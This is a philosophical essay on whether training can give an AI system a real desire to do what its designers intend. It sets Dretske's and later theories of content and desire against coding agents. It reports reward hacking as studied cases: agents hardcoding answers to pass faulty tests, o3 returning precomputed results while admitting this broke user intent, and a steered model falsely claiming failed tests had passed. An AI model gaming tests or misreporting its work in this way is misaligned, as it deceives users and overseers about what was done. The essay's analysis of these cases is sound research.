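# Could training make an AI system want what its designers intend? Learned concepts of intent and the content of desire

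## The question and the argument to be tested

Companies that make AI assistants train them in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to predict human-written text. In the second, further training shapes how it acts, such as how it answers questions or writes software. A network that predicts human text well has probably had to learn a good deal about what people want from one another, so it may already have a concept of what people intend when the second stage begins. Could further training make that concept control the network's behaviour? If it did, would the network want what its designers intend, or would it only have learned a habit that looks the same during training? Experiments on networks can help answer the first question, but the second belongs at least partly to the philosophy of mind.

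For example, suppose a company trains a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs. Each training task comes with a written description and a set of tests, which are small automatic checks that run the agent's program and compare its output with a stored answer. The agent earns a reward when every test passes, but a few of the tests are wrong. One task is to write a function that reports whether a number is prime, and one of its tests has "not prime" stored as the answer for 7. A correct function fails that test, but adding a line that returns "not prime" for 7 makes it pass and earns the agent the reward. Nobody at the company wants the extra line. The agent can tell from the description that the test is wrong, but it may add the line anyway.

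Real agents also pass tests by violating the task description. In *ImpossibleBench*, the source of the prime-number example, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) corrupted the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. An agent could then pass only by violating the description. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to tailor their code to it. On a set of repairs to multi-file software, GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, still passed 76% of the tasks in which the corruption changed one expected value, and 54% of those in which it added a check that contradicted an existing one. *SpecGuard* (2026) calls tasks "conflicted" when no program can satisfy both the description and the tests.

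### Networks, training and reward

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, organized in layers. Training adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms the numbers it receives. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every word the network reads. Researchers usually use "internal state" to mean a pattern in the activations, and often this pattern is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The activations at one layer define a point in that space, and the farther the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the state is present.

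Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found such a direction for a task going badly. They had three language models write stories about everyday tasks, some going well and some going badly, without using emotional words or stating outright how the task was going. They calculated the direction by subtracting the average activations for the good stories from the average for the bad ones. They then told the models that a repair to some code had failed its tests N times. The activations moved further along the direction as N rose, levelling off at around ten failures. Changing the number of seconds the tests had taken, in the same message, had no comparable effect. A state like this is an indicator, meaning that it reliably occurs with some condition in the world, here an accumulation of failures. A concept of intent would also be an indicator, a state or direction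 that tracks what the people who build or instruct the network want done.

During pretraining, a network receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more likely. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses an example to show why this should teach a network something about minds. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that David has been trying to get the same job for months. To continue this story plausibly, a network has to model what each of them believes and wants.

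Fine-tuning is later training, on examples or rewards, that shapes how the network acts. The coding agent is fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, the training software computes a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to strengthen the computations behind a high-scoring attempt and weaken those behind a low-scoring one. This procedure does not require the network to notice the reward, let alone like it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. A footnote in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the term is loose. METR evaluates AI models, and the models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. If they cheat there, it is probably because cheating was rewarded during training and the habit carried over.

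### Wanting what someone else wants

Philosophers treat belief and desire as attitudes to a proposition, a way things might be. An attitude's content is what it is about, and a desire's content is whatever would satisfy it. A cricket fan may want Australia to win the Ashes while a bookmaker merely believes that Australia will. The content is the same, but it plays a different role in each person's thinking. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding a concept active inside a network is not enough to identify a goal. The concepts *kill* and *humans* might both be active in a system that represents an instruction to kill humans, or in one that represents an instruction not to. A system that represents an outcome may believe that it has happened, suppose it for the sake of argument, or be trying to bring it about. Chalmers suggests "goal"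 as a less loaded word than "desire" for AI systems, since it does not presuppose a mind. Philosophers disagree about what a state needs, beyond content, to count as a desire.

The goal at issue here is unusual because it refers to somebody else's wishes. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and in a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) used the narrower name "intent alignment" for this property. The definition is modelled on a human assistant doing their best for an employer. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, A buys apples because it thinks H likes them. H in fact prefers oranges, but A was still trying to do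 what H wants. An intent-aligned goal is therefore a goal of doing what the designers or users want, whatever that turns out to be.

By this standard, the coding agent is intent-aligned but mistaken if it adds the line about 7 because it has wrongly concluded that its designers want the tests to pass by any means. If it writes the honest function because training has left it with a liking for tidy code, and what its designers want plays no part, it has done the right thing but is not intent-aligned. Its behaviour on a single task therefore cannot settle whether it is intent-aligned.

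Christiano conceded that the definition is very imprecise, since nobody has a settled account of what "trying" means for an AI system, and "what H wants" is even less clear. Christiano rejected outright the idea of inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that they are motivated to maximise it. By the same reasoning, rewarding an agent for passing tests does not by itself make passing tests its goal, nor do the designers' hopes make it want what they intend.

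### Knowing without caring

Older examples of reward hacking could be explained by the system's ignorance. METR notes that a system trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it could not have known that it was exploiting the score. That explanation no longer holds. When METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast piece of numerical code, o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, and those runs might belong with the apples example.

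An answer given afterwards is weak evidence, however, because it shows only that the network can reach the right verdict when asked. The verdict may have played no part while the network was writing the code. The reasoning traces in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) are stronger evidence, since in them models acknowledge the rules of a game, dismiss the legitimate options and only then break the rules.

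Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues went further by changing a model's behaviour without changing its knowledge. On one coding task with contradictory tests, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. When the researchers subtracted the "going badly" direction from its activations as it worked, by an amount equal to a quarter of their overall size, the rate fell to 39%. Across this range the model always recognised that no program could satisfy the tests; what changed was how long it kept trying honest repairs. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating altogether, but this was because in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that tests had passed when they had failed. Recognising that tests are contradictory is not quite the same as knowing what the designers want done about it, though the benchmark's instructions did discourage tampering with the tests.

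The gap can open even when the tests are correct. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. The 222 tests were all correct, but they could examine the library only through a demonstration program. Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, eleven of twelve runs passed at least 221. In seven of the twelve, however, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". The study is small, with eighteen runs, but it gives a clear example of a proxy, something that accompanies intent in training and can diverge from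 it.

Information about what people want sometimes strongly affects how these systems behave, so it is too early to conclude that they know what people want and are indifferent to it. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a command for stopping and calling in a human, its cheating rate on the contradictory repairs dropped from 54% to 9%. On a set of simpler problems, replacing loose instructions with strict ones cut the rate from 92% to 1%. METR, by contrast, found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where they tried it. These figures cannot show whether the instructions work, when they do, because the network has a goal of doing what people want or because training has taught it to comply with certain explicit phrases.

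### The four premises

The case for a hopeful answer runs as follows.

1. Presence: pretraining leaves the network with an internal state that indicates intent.
2. Recruitment: fine-tuning gives that state control over action because it indicates intent.
3. Content: a state so recruited, in the role of a desire, has intent as its content.
4. Ease: because the concept is already there, this outcome is likely.

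Together, the first three premises describe how a network could acquire an intent-aligned goal. The fourth is that we should expect this to happen.

Researchers can test Presence empirically by looking for the state. The story of Linda and David gives a reason to think they will find something, but a network may track what characters in a story want without having a state that tracks what a software company wants from its own agent.

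Recruitment is also an empirical question, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that a state gained its influence because of what it indicates. Suppose the coding agent has one state that indicates what its designers want and another that indicates whether the tests will pass. On every task with correct tests, honest code earns the reward, and either state could guide the agent to write it. On the few tasks with wrong tests, only the state that tracks passing leads to the reward. If the intent state still ends up influencing what the agent writes, we would need to show that it gained this influence because it indicates what the designers want.

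The premise about content is philosophical and comes from Fred Dretske. As Buckner (2022) summarises him in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Dretske held that reinforcement learning recruits indicators to control behaviour, and that a recruited state thereby acquires the function of representing what it was recruited for indicating. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that theories of this family can cover language models, because training is a kind of artificial selection. Even if so, it is unclear which part of the causal chain the content is about. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates the problem with a machine rewarded for camera images of paperclips, whose goal might be about the designers' intentions, the paperclips or the stream of images. The coding agent's goal might likewise be about what the company wants, working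 programs or a "passed" report. Counting the runs in which the agent cheats will not decide this without a theory of content to interpret the count.

Ease is a claim about probability, so evidence about training bears on it directly. Carlsmith gives a reason to believe it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Pretraining gives networks human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. A system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but having them early makes it more likely that they will end up structuring its motives. Humans, by contrast, lacked a concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection could not have given them fitness as a goal. The comparison is fair, but it supports something weaker than premise 4. An outcome can become much more likely and still be improbable, and pretraining presumably also gives networks the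 concept of passing a test, which could structure their motives instead.

One can accept some of these premises and reject others. Somebody who grants Presence and denies Recruitment expects the agent that knows the test is wrong and adds the line. Somebody who grants both may still reject Content, perhaps because they doubt that a network has desires at all, and yet expect the network to behave well. Petersen remarks that a superintelligent system which behaves as though it valued paperclips above everything is no less dangerous if philosophers deny that it has real values. Presumably a system that behaves well is likewise no less safe if they deny it. One can also accept the first three premises and reject Ease, holding that an intent-aligned goal is possible but that ordinary training will usually produce something else. Carlsmith gives much weight to early human concepts but shares the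 worry that AI systems built with current techniques will still have motives that are strange in important ways. Carlsmith's hope for safety is that a system with quite alien motives might still be safe enough if it refuses to go rogue on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, although relying on this in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

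## Dretske's account of how a state gets content by being recruited

Dretske developed the theory behind the premise about content while asking how a person's reasons can explain what the person does. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he imagines going to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is still a beer in the fridge. Biologists should one day be able to explain the same walk by nerve impulses and muscle contractions, which makes it unclear what the thought about beer contributes. Even if the thought is itself a brain state with effects, its content might make no difference to those effects. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives the example of an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The words have a meaning, but the glass would break whatever they meant. Dretske wanted to show that content does make a difference. His answer depends on an account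 of where content comes from, which is the only part the argument about AI needs.

### Indication and function

Dretske's theory starts from a relation he called indication. *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) explains that C indicates F if C would not have occurred unless F had. When Dretske's doorbell rings, it indicates that someone is at the door, because it would not be ringing otherwise. In a neighbourhood where animals regularly press the buttons, a ring would not indicate a visitor. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) reports that Dretske later defined indication more exactly in a reply to critics. C indicates F just in case, given C and certain fixed background conditions, the probability of F is one: P(F | C) = 1.

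It follows that indication cannot be false. If squirrels sometimes ring the bell, a ring indicates only that something has pressed the button, and that is true even when there is no visitor. Beliefs can be false, and philosophers often treat the possibility of error as essential to representation. Indication is also less specific than belief. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) mentions a tree whose fifth ring is unusually wide. The ring indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. But a belief about the tree's growth need not be a belief about rain.

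Dretske tried to close both gaps with the idea of a function. A state represents F if it has the function of indicating F. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin even when it is too damaged to do so. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating F can occur when F is absent, and it then misrepresents how things are. And although a state indicates many things, it might have the function of indicating only one of them.

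### Triggering and structuring causes

To explain how a state could get such a function without anyone assigning it, Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. Ludwig's thermostat turns on the heater when the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The falling temperature bends a strip made of two metals, which closes a circuit and sends current to the heater. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause because it sets off the process. It does not explain why the strip controls the heater and not the washing machine. The strip controls the heater because a person wired the system that way, and Dretske called this earlier wiring the structuring cause.

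The two explanations are compatible. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend's house in which a thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. A visitor could trace the whole circuit and still wonder why anyone had built it that way. Perhaps the open door cools the house or lets the dog out. Dretske also applied the term "structuring cause" to the standing conditions that a past event leaves behind. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he gives the example of a computer cursor. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

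Dretske then defined behaviour so that it, too, has structuring causes. When a rat presses a lever, the behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state, C, causes the movement of its paw, M, rather than M alone. If an experimenter pushes the paw down, the same movement occurs, but the rat has not done anything. Asking why the rat pressed the lever can therefore mean asking what set off C, or asking why C causes this movement rather than another, or none.

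The engineer connected the thermostat's strip to the heater because the strip's curvature indicates temperature, so the structuring explanation of the thermostat's behavior includes indication. But the engineer already had beliefs and purposes, so the example cannot show how content arises where there was none. Dretske needed a case in which something without beliefs makes the connection, and he found it in learning.

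### The rat in the Skinner box

The schema has three steps.

1. An internal state C indicates a condition F.
2. Learning makes C a cause of movement M, because C indicates F.
3. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, so it represents F and can misrepresent it.

Dretske's main example is operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of what it does. A rat is placed in a Skinner box, a cage with a light, a bar and a food dispenser. In Stich's version, the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and closes switch B. Switch B connects the bar to the dispenser, so pressing the bar delivers food only when the light is on.

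At the start, the rat has a perceptual state C that occurs when the light is on, and many other states that track other things about the cage. None of these states makes it press the bar. Sooner or later the rat happens to press while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, C comes to cause pressing. The triggering explanation of a later press is that light reaches the rat's eye and produces C, which makes the paw move. The structuring explanation is that C, of all the rat's states, came to cause pressing because it indicated the light and the food depended on the light. If the experimenter had made the food depend on a tone instead, a state indicating the tone would have come to cause pressing.

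C now has the function of indicating that the light is on. Suppose the experimenter later produces C artificially by stimulating the rat's visual system in the dark. C does not indicate the light, because there is no light, but it still has the function it acquired in training. It therefore misrepresents the light as being on, and the rat presses the bar without getting a reward.

Lockery and Stich compared this account with what neurobiologists knew about learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which draws in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Each sensory neuron in the siphon responds to touch in one region and connects directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill's response to that neuron grew stronger, but its response to an unpaired neuron did not. Training strengthened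 a connection that already existed, whereas an electrician installing a thermostat runs a new wire. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference does not matter to the theory, so long as what a state indicates explains why learning strengthened its connection and not another's. If they are right, the same holds for neural networks, where training also adjusts the strength of existing connections.

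According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held in 1986 that only creatures capable of learning could have states with determinate content. By 1988 he seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still thought learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

### A belief, and not yet a desire

Dretske thought the rat ends up with a belief about the light, or at least a simple precursor that he called a proto-belief. He took from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are like maps by which we steer. He described beliefs as "internal structures that have acquired control over output" because of what they indicate, and C has come to control the rat's behavior because it indicates the light.

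C is not a desire for the light, however. If the rat wants anything here, it is food, and Dretske located that desire in the rat's tendency to form links that lead to food. Suppose that fine-tuning recruits the coding agent's concept of intent just as conditioning recruits C. On Dretske's theory, the agent then has a belief about what its designers want, and this belief guides the code it writes. But an accurate belief about what other people want can guide someone who does not want to do it, such as a con artist. The premise about content is about a state recruited "in the role of a desire", while the recruitment schema explains only how a state is recruited as a belief. Someone could therefore accept Dretske's whole account of the rat and still deny that an agent trained in this way would want to do what its designers intend.

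### Does the content explain anything?

Many of Dretske's critics deny that he succeeded in giving content a part in causing behaviour. Ludwig argues that content comes too late to play that part. C acquires the function of indicating the light only after conditioning has made it a cause of pressing, so having that function cannot be what made it a cause. C became a cause because it indicated the light during training, before it represented anything. In reply to an early version of this objection, Dretske said that content is still relevant as a pointer to those past facts. Ludwig found this puzzling, since we could then cite the past facts directly and leave content out.

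Ludwig also substituted Dretske's definition of representation into an ordinary explanation, so that "C causes M because C represents F" becomes "C causes M because C came to cause some movement because it indicated F". The result has one explanation inside another, as if the fact that indication explains the link were a further cause of the link. Dretske could avoid this by saying that C represents F whenever it has indicated F in the past. But then almost everything would have content, because almost everything that has existed for a while has indicated something.

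Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, discusses a similar charge from Lynne Rudder Baker, who thought the theory circular because it explains a state's meaning by its role in structuring behaviour, and that role by its meaning. Richardson accepts the charge and proposes a repair. Nervous systems keep connections that sensory information often passes through and eliminate those it never uses. A state might therefore acquire a "standby function" of indicating something before it controls any movement, simply because such information tends to be useful. Its meaning would then come before its recruitment and could help to explain why the state was recruited. If this is right, a network's concept of intent might already have content at the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning would only have to give it control over behaviour. But the repair changes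 the theory considerably, since recruitment for action was supposed to be what turned an indicator into a representation.

Hofmann and Schulte (2014) argue in *The structuring causes of behavior* that Dretske's claim forces him to distinguish meanings far more finely than seems plausible. They then argue that even these finely distinguished facts about meaning are worse candidates for structuring causes than facts about information, that is, about what a state indicates. Finally, they argue that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning that two conditions were present together, rather than facts about information. On this view, the rat's behaviour was shaped by C and the light occurring together when pressing brought food, and whether C *would* have occurred without the light made no difference to what the rat learned.

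None of this does much harm to the argument about AI. To know whether a state in the coding agent is about what its designers want, we need its history to determine its content. We do not also need that content, as opposed to the history, to cause the agent's behaviour. Even if Dretske had failed completely to explain how reasons fit into a world of causes, he might still have been right about what the rat's state represents.

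The last stage of Hofmann and Schulte's argument does affect Dretske's account of content. Dretske said that a state represents F if learning recruited it because it *indicated* F. If learning responds only to what occurred together, no state meets this condition as he wrote it. The obvious remedy is to replace indication with co-occurrence, and Rupert's sympathetic restatement of Dretske comes close to doing so. Rupert describes a state that cows normally set off but horses sometimes do too. By the strict definition, it indicates only "cow or horse". Yet if the state led the person who had it to fetch a milking stool, and this succeeded when the animal was a cow, the state acquires the function of indicating cows, even though the probability of a cow given the state is below one. The looser version is better suited to language models, because their internal states will rarely track anything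 interesting with certainty.

Ludwig also objects to the role Dretske gives to history. If we became convinced that someone, perhaps ourselves, had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still explain that person's actions by their reasons, although they would have no learning history for Dretske to cite. Ludwig takes this as evidence that recruitment is not necessary for content. That may be right, but the premise about content is only that recruitment is *sufficient*.

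### Beliefs with more than one use

A belief is not tied to any one movement. Ludwig's example is the belief that you have insulted me. If I am timid, it may cause no behaviour. If I am quick to anger, I may insult you back, hit you or plot your downfall, and next week the same belief may lead to something else. Dretske's theory explains why an internal state C causes a movement M. When C later causes a different movement, how it came to cause M seems irrelevant.

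This is another objection about explanation, but it becomes an objection about content once Dretske's defender tries to answer it. The natural answer is that learning recruits C for a general role, in which C causes different movements depending on what else the animal believes and wants. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could give C this role, which depends on what C is about. The process that strengthens a link reacts only to nearby stimuli, such as food in the mouth, and it reacts in the same way whatever distant condition C indicates.

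This worry can be partly answered. Nothing in the rat's reward system needs to detect the relation between C and the light, because the experimenter's wiring has already made food depend on the light. Rewards can therefore select a state for its relation to something distant, even though selection reacts only to something near. This leaves open whether the state is *about* the distant thing, and it does not explain how a state acquires many uses at once. To explain that, a defender has to replace simple conditioning with a richer kind of learning, as Rupert's own theory does. It counts a state as a mental representation if it helps to produce intelligent behaviour partly through what it tracks, and if it has come to do so through processes such as backpropagation, a method for working out how each weight in a network contributed to an error. Ludwig's objection shows that the rat is too simple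 a model for most human beliefs, but it does not rule out that some other learning process could do better.

### Is the content definite enough?

Stich's objections concern content. While the rat's light is on, C indicates the light, but it also indicates that switch A is closed, that switch B is closed, that the experimenter is in the lab and that pressing the bar will produce food. Dretske's answer was that C has the function of indicating, and so represents, whichever condition explains why it causes M, but several of these conditions seem to explain this equally well. The choice among them affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the dispenser but leaves the light working. C is then still correct if it represents the light, but false if it represents that pressing the bar will produce food.

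Stich argues that the problem also arises outside laboratories. He gives the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner Clyde fumbles with the lock and beats him when drunk. Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The internal state that makes him hide might represent the sound, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's mood or the beating he will get if he does not hide.

Lockery and Stich develop this point with one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they feed on, and a bird that eats one learns to avoid them. It then also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. If some of the monarchs it ate were harmless too, Dretske's principle implies that the bird's state should represent only *noxious* monarchs, because only they provided the punishment that gave the state control. By the same reasoning, if a rat's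 pressing earns food on only some of the occasions when the light is on, its state would represent only the flashes that led to food. Yet the rat cannot tell those flashes from the others, and it keeps pressing at all of them. If a state instead represents everything that sets it off, the bird's state is about both monarchs and viceroys, and it can never be wrong.

Stich adds a case in which it is unclear even what a state indicates. Viceroys are common at one end of a region, absent at the other and gradually rarer in between. Somewhere in the region, a bird's state must change from indicating "monarch or viceroy" to indicating "monarch", but any particular place seems arbitrary. Richardson reports that Dretske responded by requiring perfect reliability, so that the state indicates monarchs only where the chance of meeting a viceroy is zero. Richardson objects that a stray wind could blow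 a viceroy anywhere. If Dretske meant only that the chance must be negligible, he would have to say how small that is, and any threshold would again seem arbitrary.

Lockery and Stich conclude from such cases that conditioning is a poor model of human thought. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, though Jocasta was his mother. A man may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. Nothing in the rat's training prepares it for distinctions like these. Lockery and Stich do think that Dretske's notion is useful for animals, since it helps explain why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them.

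The argument about AI needs content definite enough to distinguish what the designers want from the tests passing. It does not need content as fine-grained as Oedipus's, so it does not matter whether the coding agent thinks of its designers as "my designers" or as "the people at the company", provided these are the same people. On Rupert's reading, the theory can distinguish two such conditions if one sometimes occurred without the other during learning, as with cows and horses. But it then selects the condition that went with success, which is how the bird ended up with a belief about noxious monarchs only. In the coding agent's training, that condition was the tests passing.

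## What would make a recruited concept a desire

Dretske gave a separate account of desire in the fifth chapter of *Explaining Behavior*. Suppose an internal state indicates some condition, and making a movement M in that condition produces a stimulus R. As Ludwig summarises it, an animal has a "pure desire" for R if it tends, in such cases, to form a link between the state and M. On this account, the rat's pure desire is for food, and training it to respond to a tone instead of the light would change its beliefs but not this desire.

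For the coding agent, R is the reward, or perhaps the passing tests that lead to it. On a literal reading of Dretske, the agent wants whatever reinforces it, no matter how much control over its behavior fine-tuning gives to its concept of intent. On this reading, its designers' wishes are only useful information about how to get R.

Another difficulty is that the tendency to form links is part of the rat, but in the agent's case it belongs to the company's training software. Once the company stops training the agent and releases it, the weights stay fixed, so Dretske's definition seems to imply that the released agent has no pure desires, although it writes the same code as it did on the last day of training.

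The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls a desire intrinsic if someone wants a thing at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it only as a means. An agent that wants the tests to pass could come to want to do what its designers want as a means, if it believes that doing so will usually make the tests pass. But that desire would lapse on the task where the test has the wrong answer for 7, because honest code fails that test. An intent-aligned agent needs an intrinsic desire to do what its designers want. Its desire to write an honest prime-checker would then be what philosophers call a realizer desire, because writing the function is an instance of doing what the designers want, not a means to it.

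The premise about content therefore needs a theory of desire that allows intent itself to be the object of an intrinsic desire. Dretske's own definition does not allow this for an agent whose reward comes from tests.

### Recruitment without a goal

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives an independent reason to think that recruitment is not enough. AlexNet is a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. At each training step, it assigns every category a probability for a given image, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. If a pattern of activation comes to occur with pictures of pandas, training gives it control over the output "panda" because it occurs with pandas, which is all that Dretske's conditions require. Yet AlexNet has no goal. It performs a function, but so does a heart, which is not an agent.

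Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet's output for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A system trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, can act now to reach a situation in which more reward is available later. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games with an algorithm called Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of

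R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a coding agent learned in this way, every estimate starts at 0, and γ is 0.9. Opening a file earns nothing, but it reveals a bug, and fixing the bug earns a reward of 1. The first time the agent fixes the bug, the correction is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the estimate for fixing the bug rises to 1, then the next time the agent opens the file, the correction for that step is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The agent comes to open files because of what opening them leads to. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and holds that it makes reinforcement learners agents, whereas AlexNet is not one. Developers usually train language models with other algorithms, but these also strengthen early steps that lead to a later reward.

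By this standard, the coding agent has a goal. Pretraining alone would probably not have given it one, since the correct next word in a document does not depend on what the network predicted for the previous word. But Butlin's argument does not determine *which* goal the agent has. Opening the file is an equally sensible step whether the goal is to satisfy the designers or to pass the tests.

### The reward theory and a model that grades

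Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's suggestion into a full theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that to desire p is "to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning". *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) reports that Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder later described desiring p as constituting p as a reward, where a reward is anything that triggers a particular kind of learning. This small change from Dretske's account makes what the learner wants depend on what its reward system represents, so it can want something more remote than food in the mouth.

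On this theory, the brain's reward system continually estimates how much reward to expect and how much is arriving. The learning signal is the second estimate minus the first. A positive signal makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely. Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then he wanted her to smile, presumably because a smile signifies her approval.

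On this theory, desire commonly causes pleasure and action, but neither is part of what desire is. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan supports separating desire from pleasure with a study of hospitalised heroin addicts. They would press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so low that they rated it worthless, but not for salt water. If wanting does not require enjoyment, a machine's lack of feelings does not by itself show that it lacks desires.

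When tests set the coding agent's reward, the reward theory gives no more reason than Dretske's to expect that training will make the agent want what its designers intend. Nothing in the test script represents what the designers want. The agent may represent it very well, but that representation isn't used to compute the learning signal.

The case changes if the company instead uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a rater that works from written principles. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe fine-tuning as getting "humans or other AI" to rate responses, and pushing the model towards those that rate highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, AI systems do the rating.

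1. The agent attempts the prime-number task, with or without the extra line about 7.
2. A second language model, the grader, receives the attempt, the task description and a list of principles. One principle is to do what the author of the description would want, even if a test contradicts it.
3. The grader works out what the author wanted and gives the attempt a score.
4. The training software uses the score as the reward and adjusts the agent's weights.

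Here a representation of intent does drive reward-based learning, so something appears to satisfy the definition, though it is less clear what. The grader has the representation, but its weights do not change, and it need not care about the result. The agent learns, but the representation that drives its learning is in another network. Similarly, when parents give a child sweets for good manners, their idea of good manners drives the child's learning, but the child might only want sweets.

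The definition best fits the evaluating and acting components taken together. Brains also have circuits that evaluate and circuits that produce movement, and we attribute the desire to the whole person. Tan makes a similar argument about "actor–critic" systems, in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them, and concludes that such machines can plausibly have desires because desire depends on the learning signal, not on the material that produces it.

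But the company releases only the agent, so the pair no longer exists. Schroeder does allow for inactive desires, since people keep their desires while they sleep. He holds that to desire something is to be organised so that representations of it, *if* they occur, will contribute to a reward signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb that stays wired to its switch when the light is off. Removing the grader, however, removes the connection to the reward signal. If the pair wanted to satisfy the designers, that desire ended with the training, and the agent that customers use never had it.

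One could treat this as an objection to the reward theory. Critics already find it hard to accept that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to do anything about them. Anyone who accepts this may not mind a desire that disappears while the behaviour stays the same. Even so, the released agent is the one that might do harm, and we cannot learn much about that agent from a theory that places the desire elsewhere.

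One way to bring the desire back into the agent is for the company to use the same network to write code and to grade it, and to let the agent keep learning from those grades after release. The concept of intent that guides its code could then also drive its learning. On the reward theory, the agent would then want what its designers intend, provided the concept it grades with really is about intent.

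The other way is to change the theory. Pober imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something is for the reward system to treat it as rewarding when it arrives, which seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs before she tasted them. Pober instead identifies a desire for p with the reward system's prediction that p will be rewarding. A trained network can retain such predictions, as DQN retains its estimates of Q. If the released agent still predicts reward from doing what its designers want, it has at least part of what Pober's theory requires. But it no longer corrects those predictions, and a system that cannot learn may not be a reward system in Pober's sense.

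### Desire as a state with a job to do

David Papineau's theory makes it easier to attribute the desire to the agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a desire's content is the effect that the desire has the function of producing. A state has this function if past selection favoured it for producing that effect. The selection may be natural selection or the individual's own learning, and in learning the relevant effects are those that constituted a reward. A state keeps its function after the selection ends, so the agent can have the desire even though it has stopped learning.

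On this theory, the agent's concept of intent is also a desire if training strengthened the concept's influence because it brought about what the designers wanted. The same state can be recruited, in Dretske's sense, for indicating a condition and have a function, in Papineau's sense, because of its results. Suppose a state in the agent occurs when the designers want an honest prime-checker, and helps to produce one. If training selected the state for both relations, it has the functions of indicating what the designers want and of bringing it about.

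Ruth Millikan, who also explains content by function, calls states that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations. A beaver's tail-splash, for example, signals danger to other beavers and sends them diving for cover. A pushmi-pullyu concept of intent would close the gap in the argument, because the agent would not need a further desire to make it act on what it knows, whereas the con artist, who also tracks what people want, does need one.

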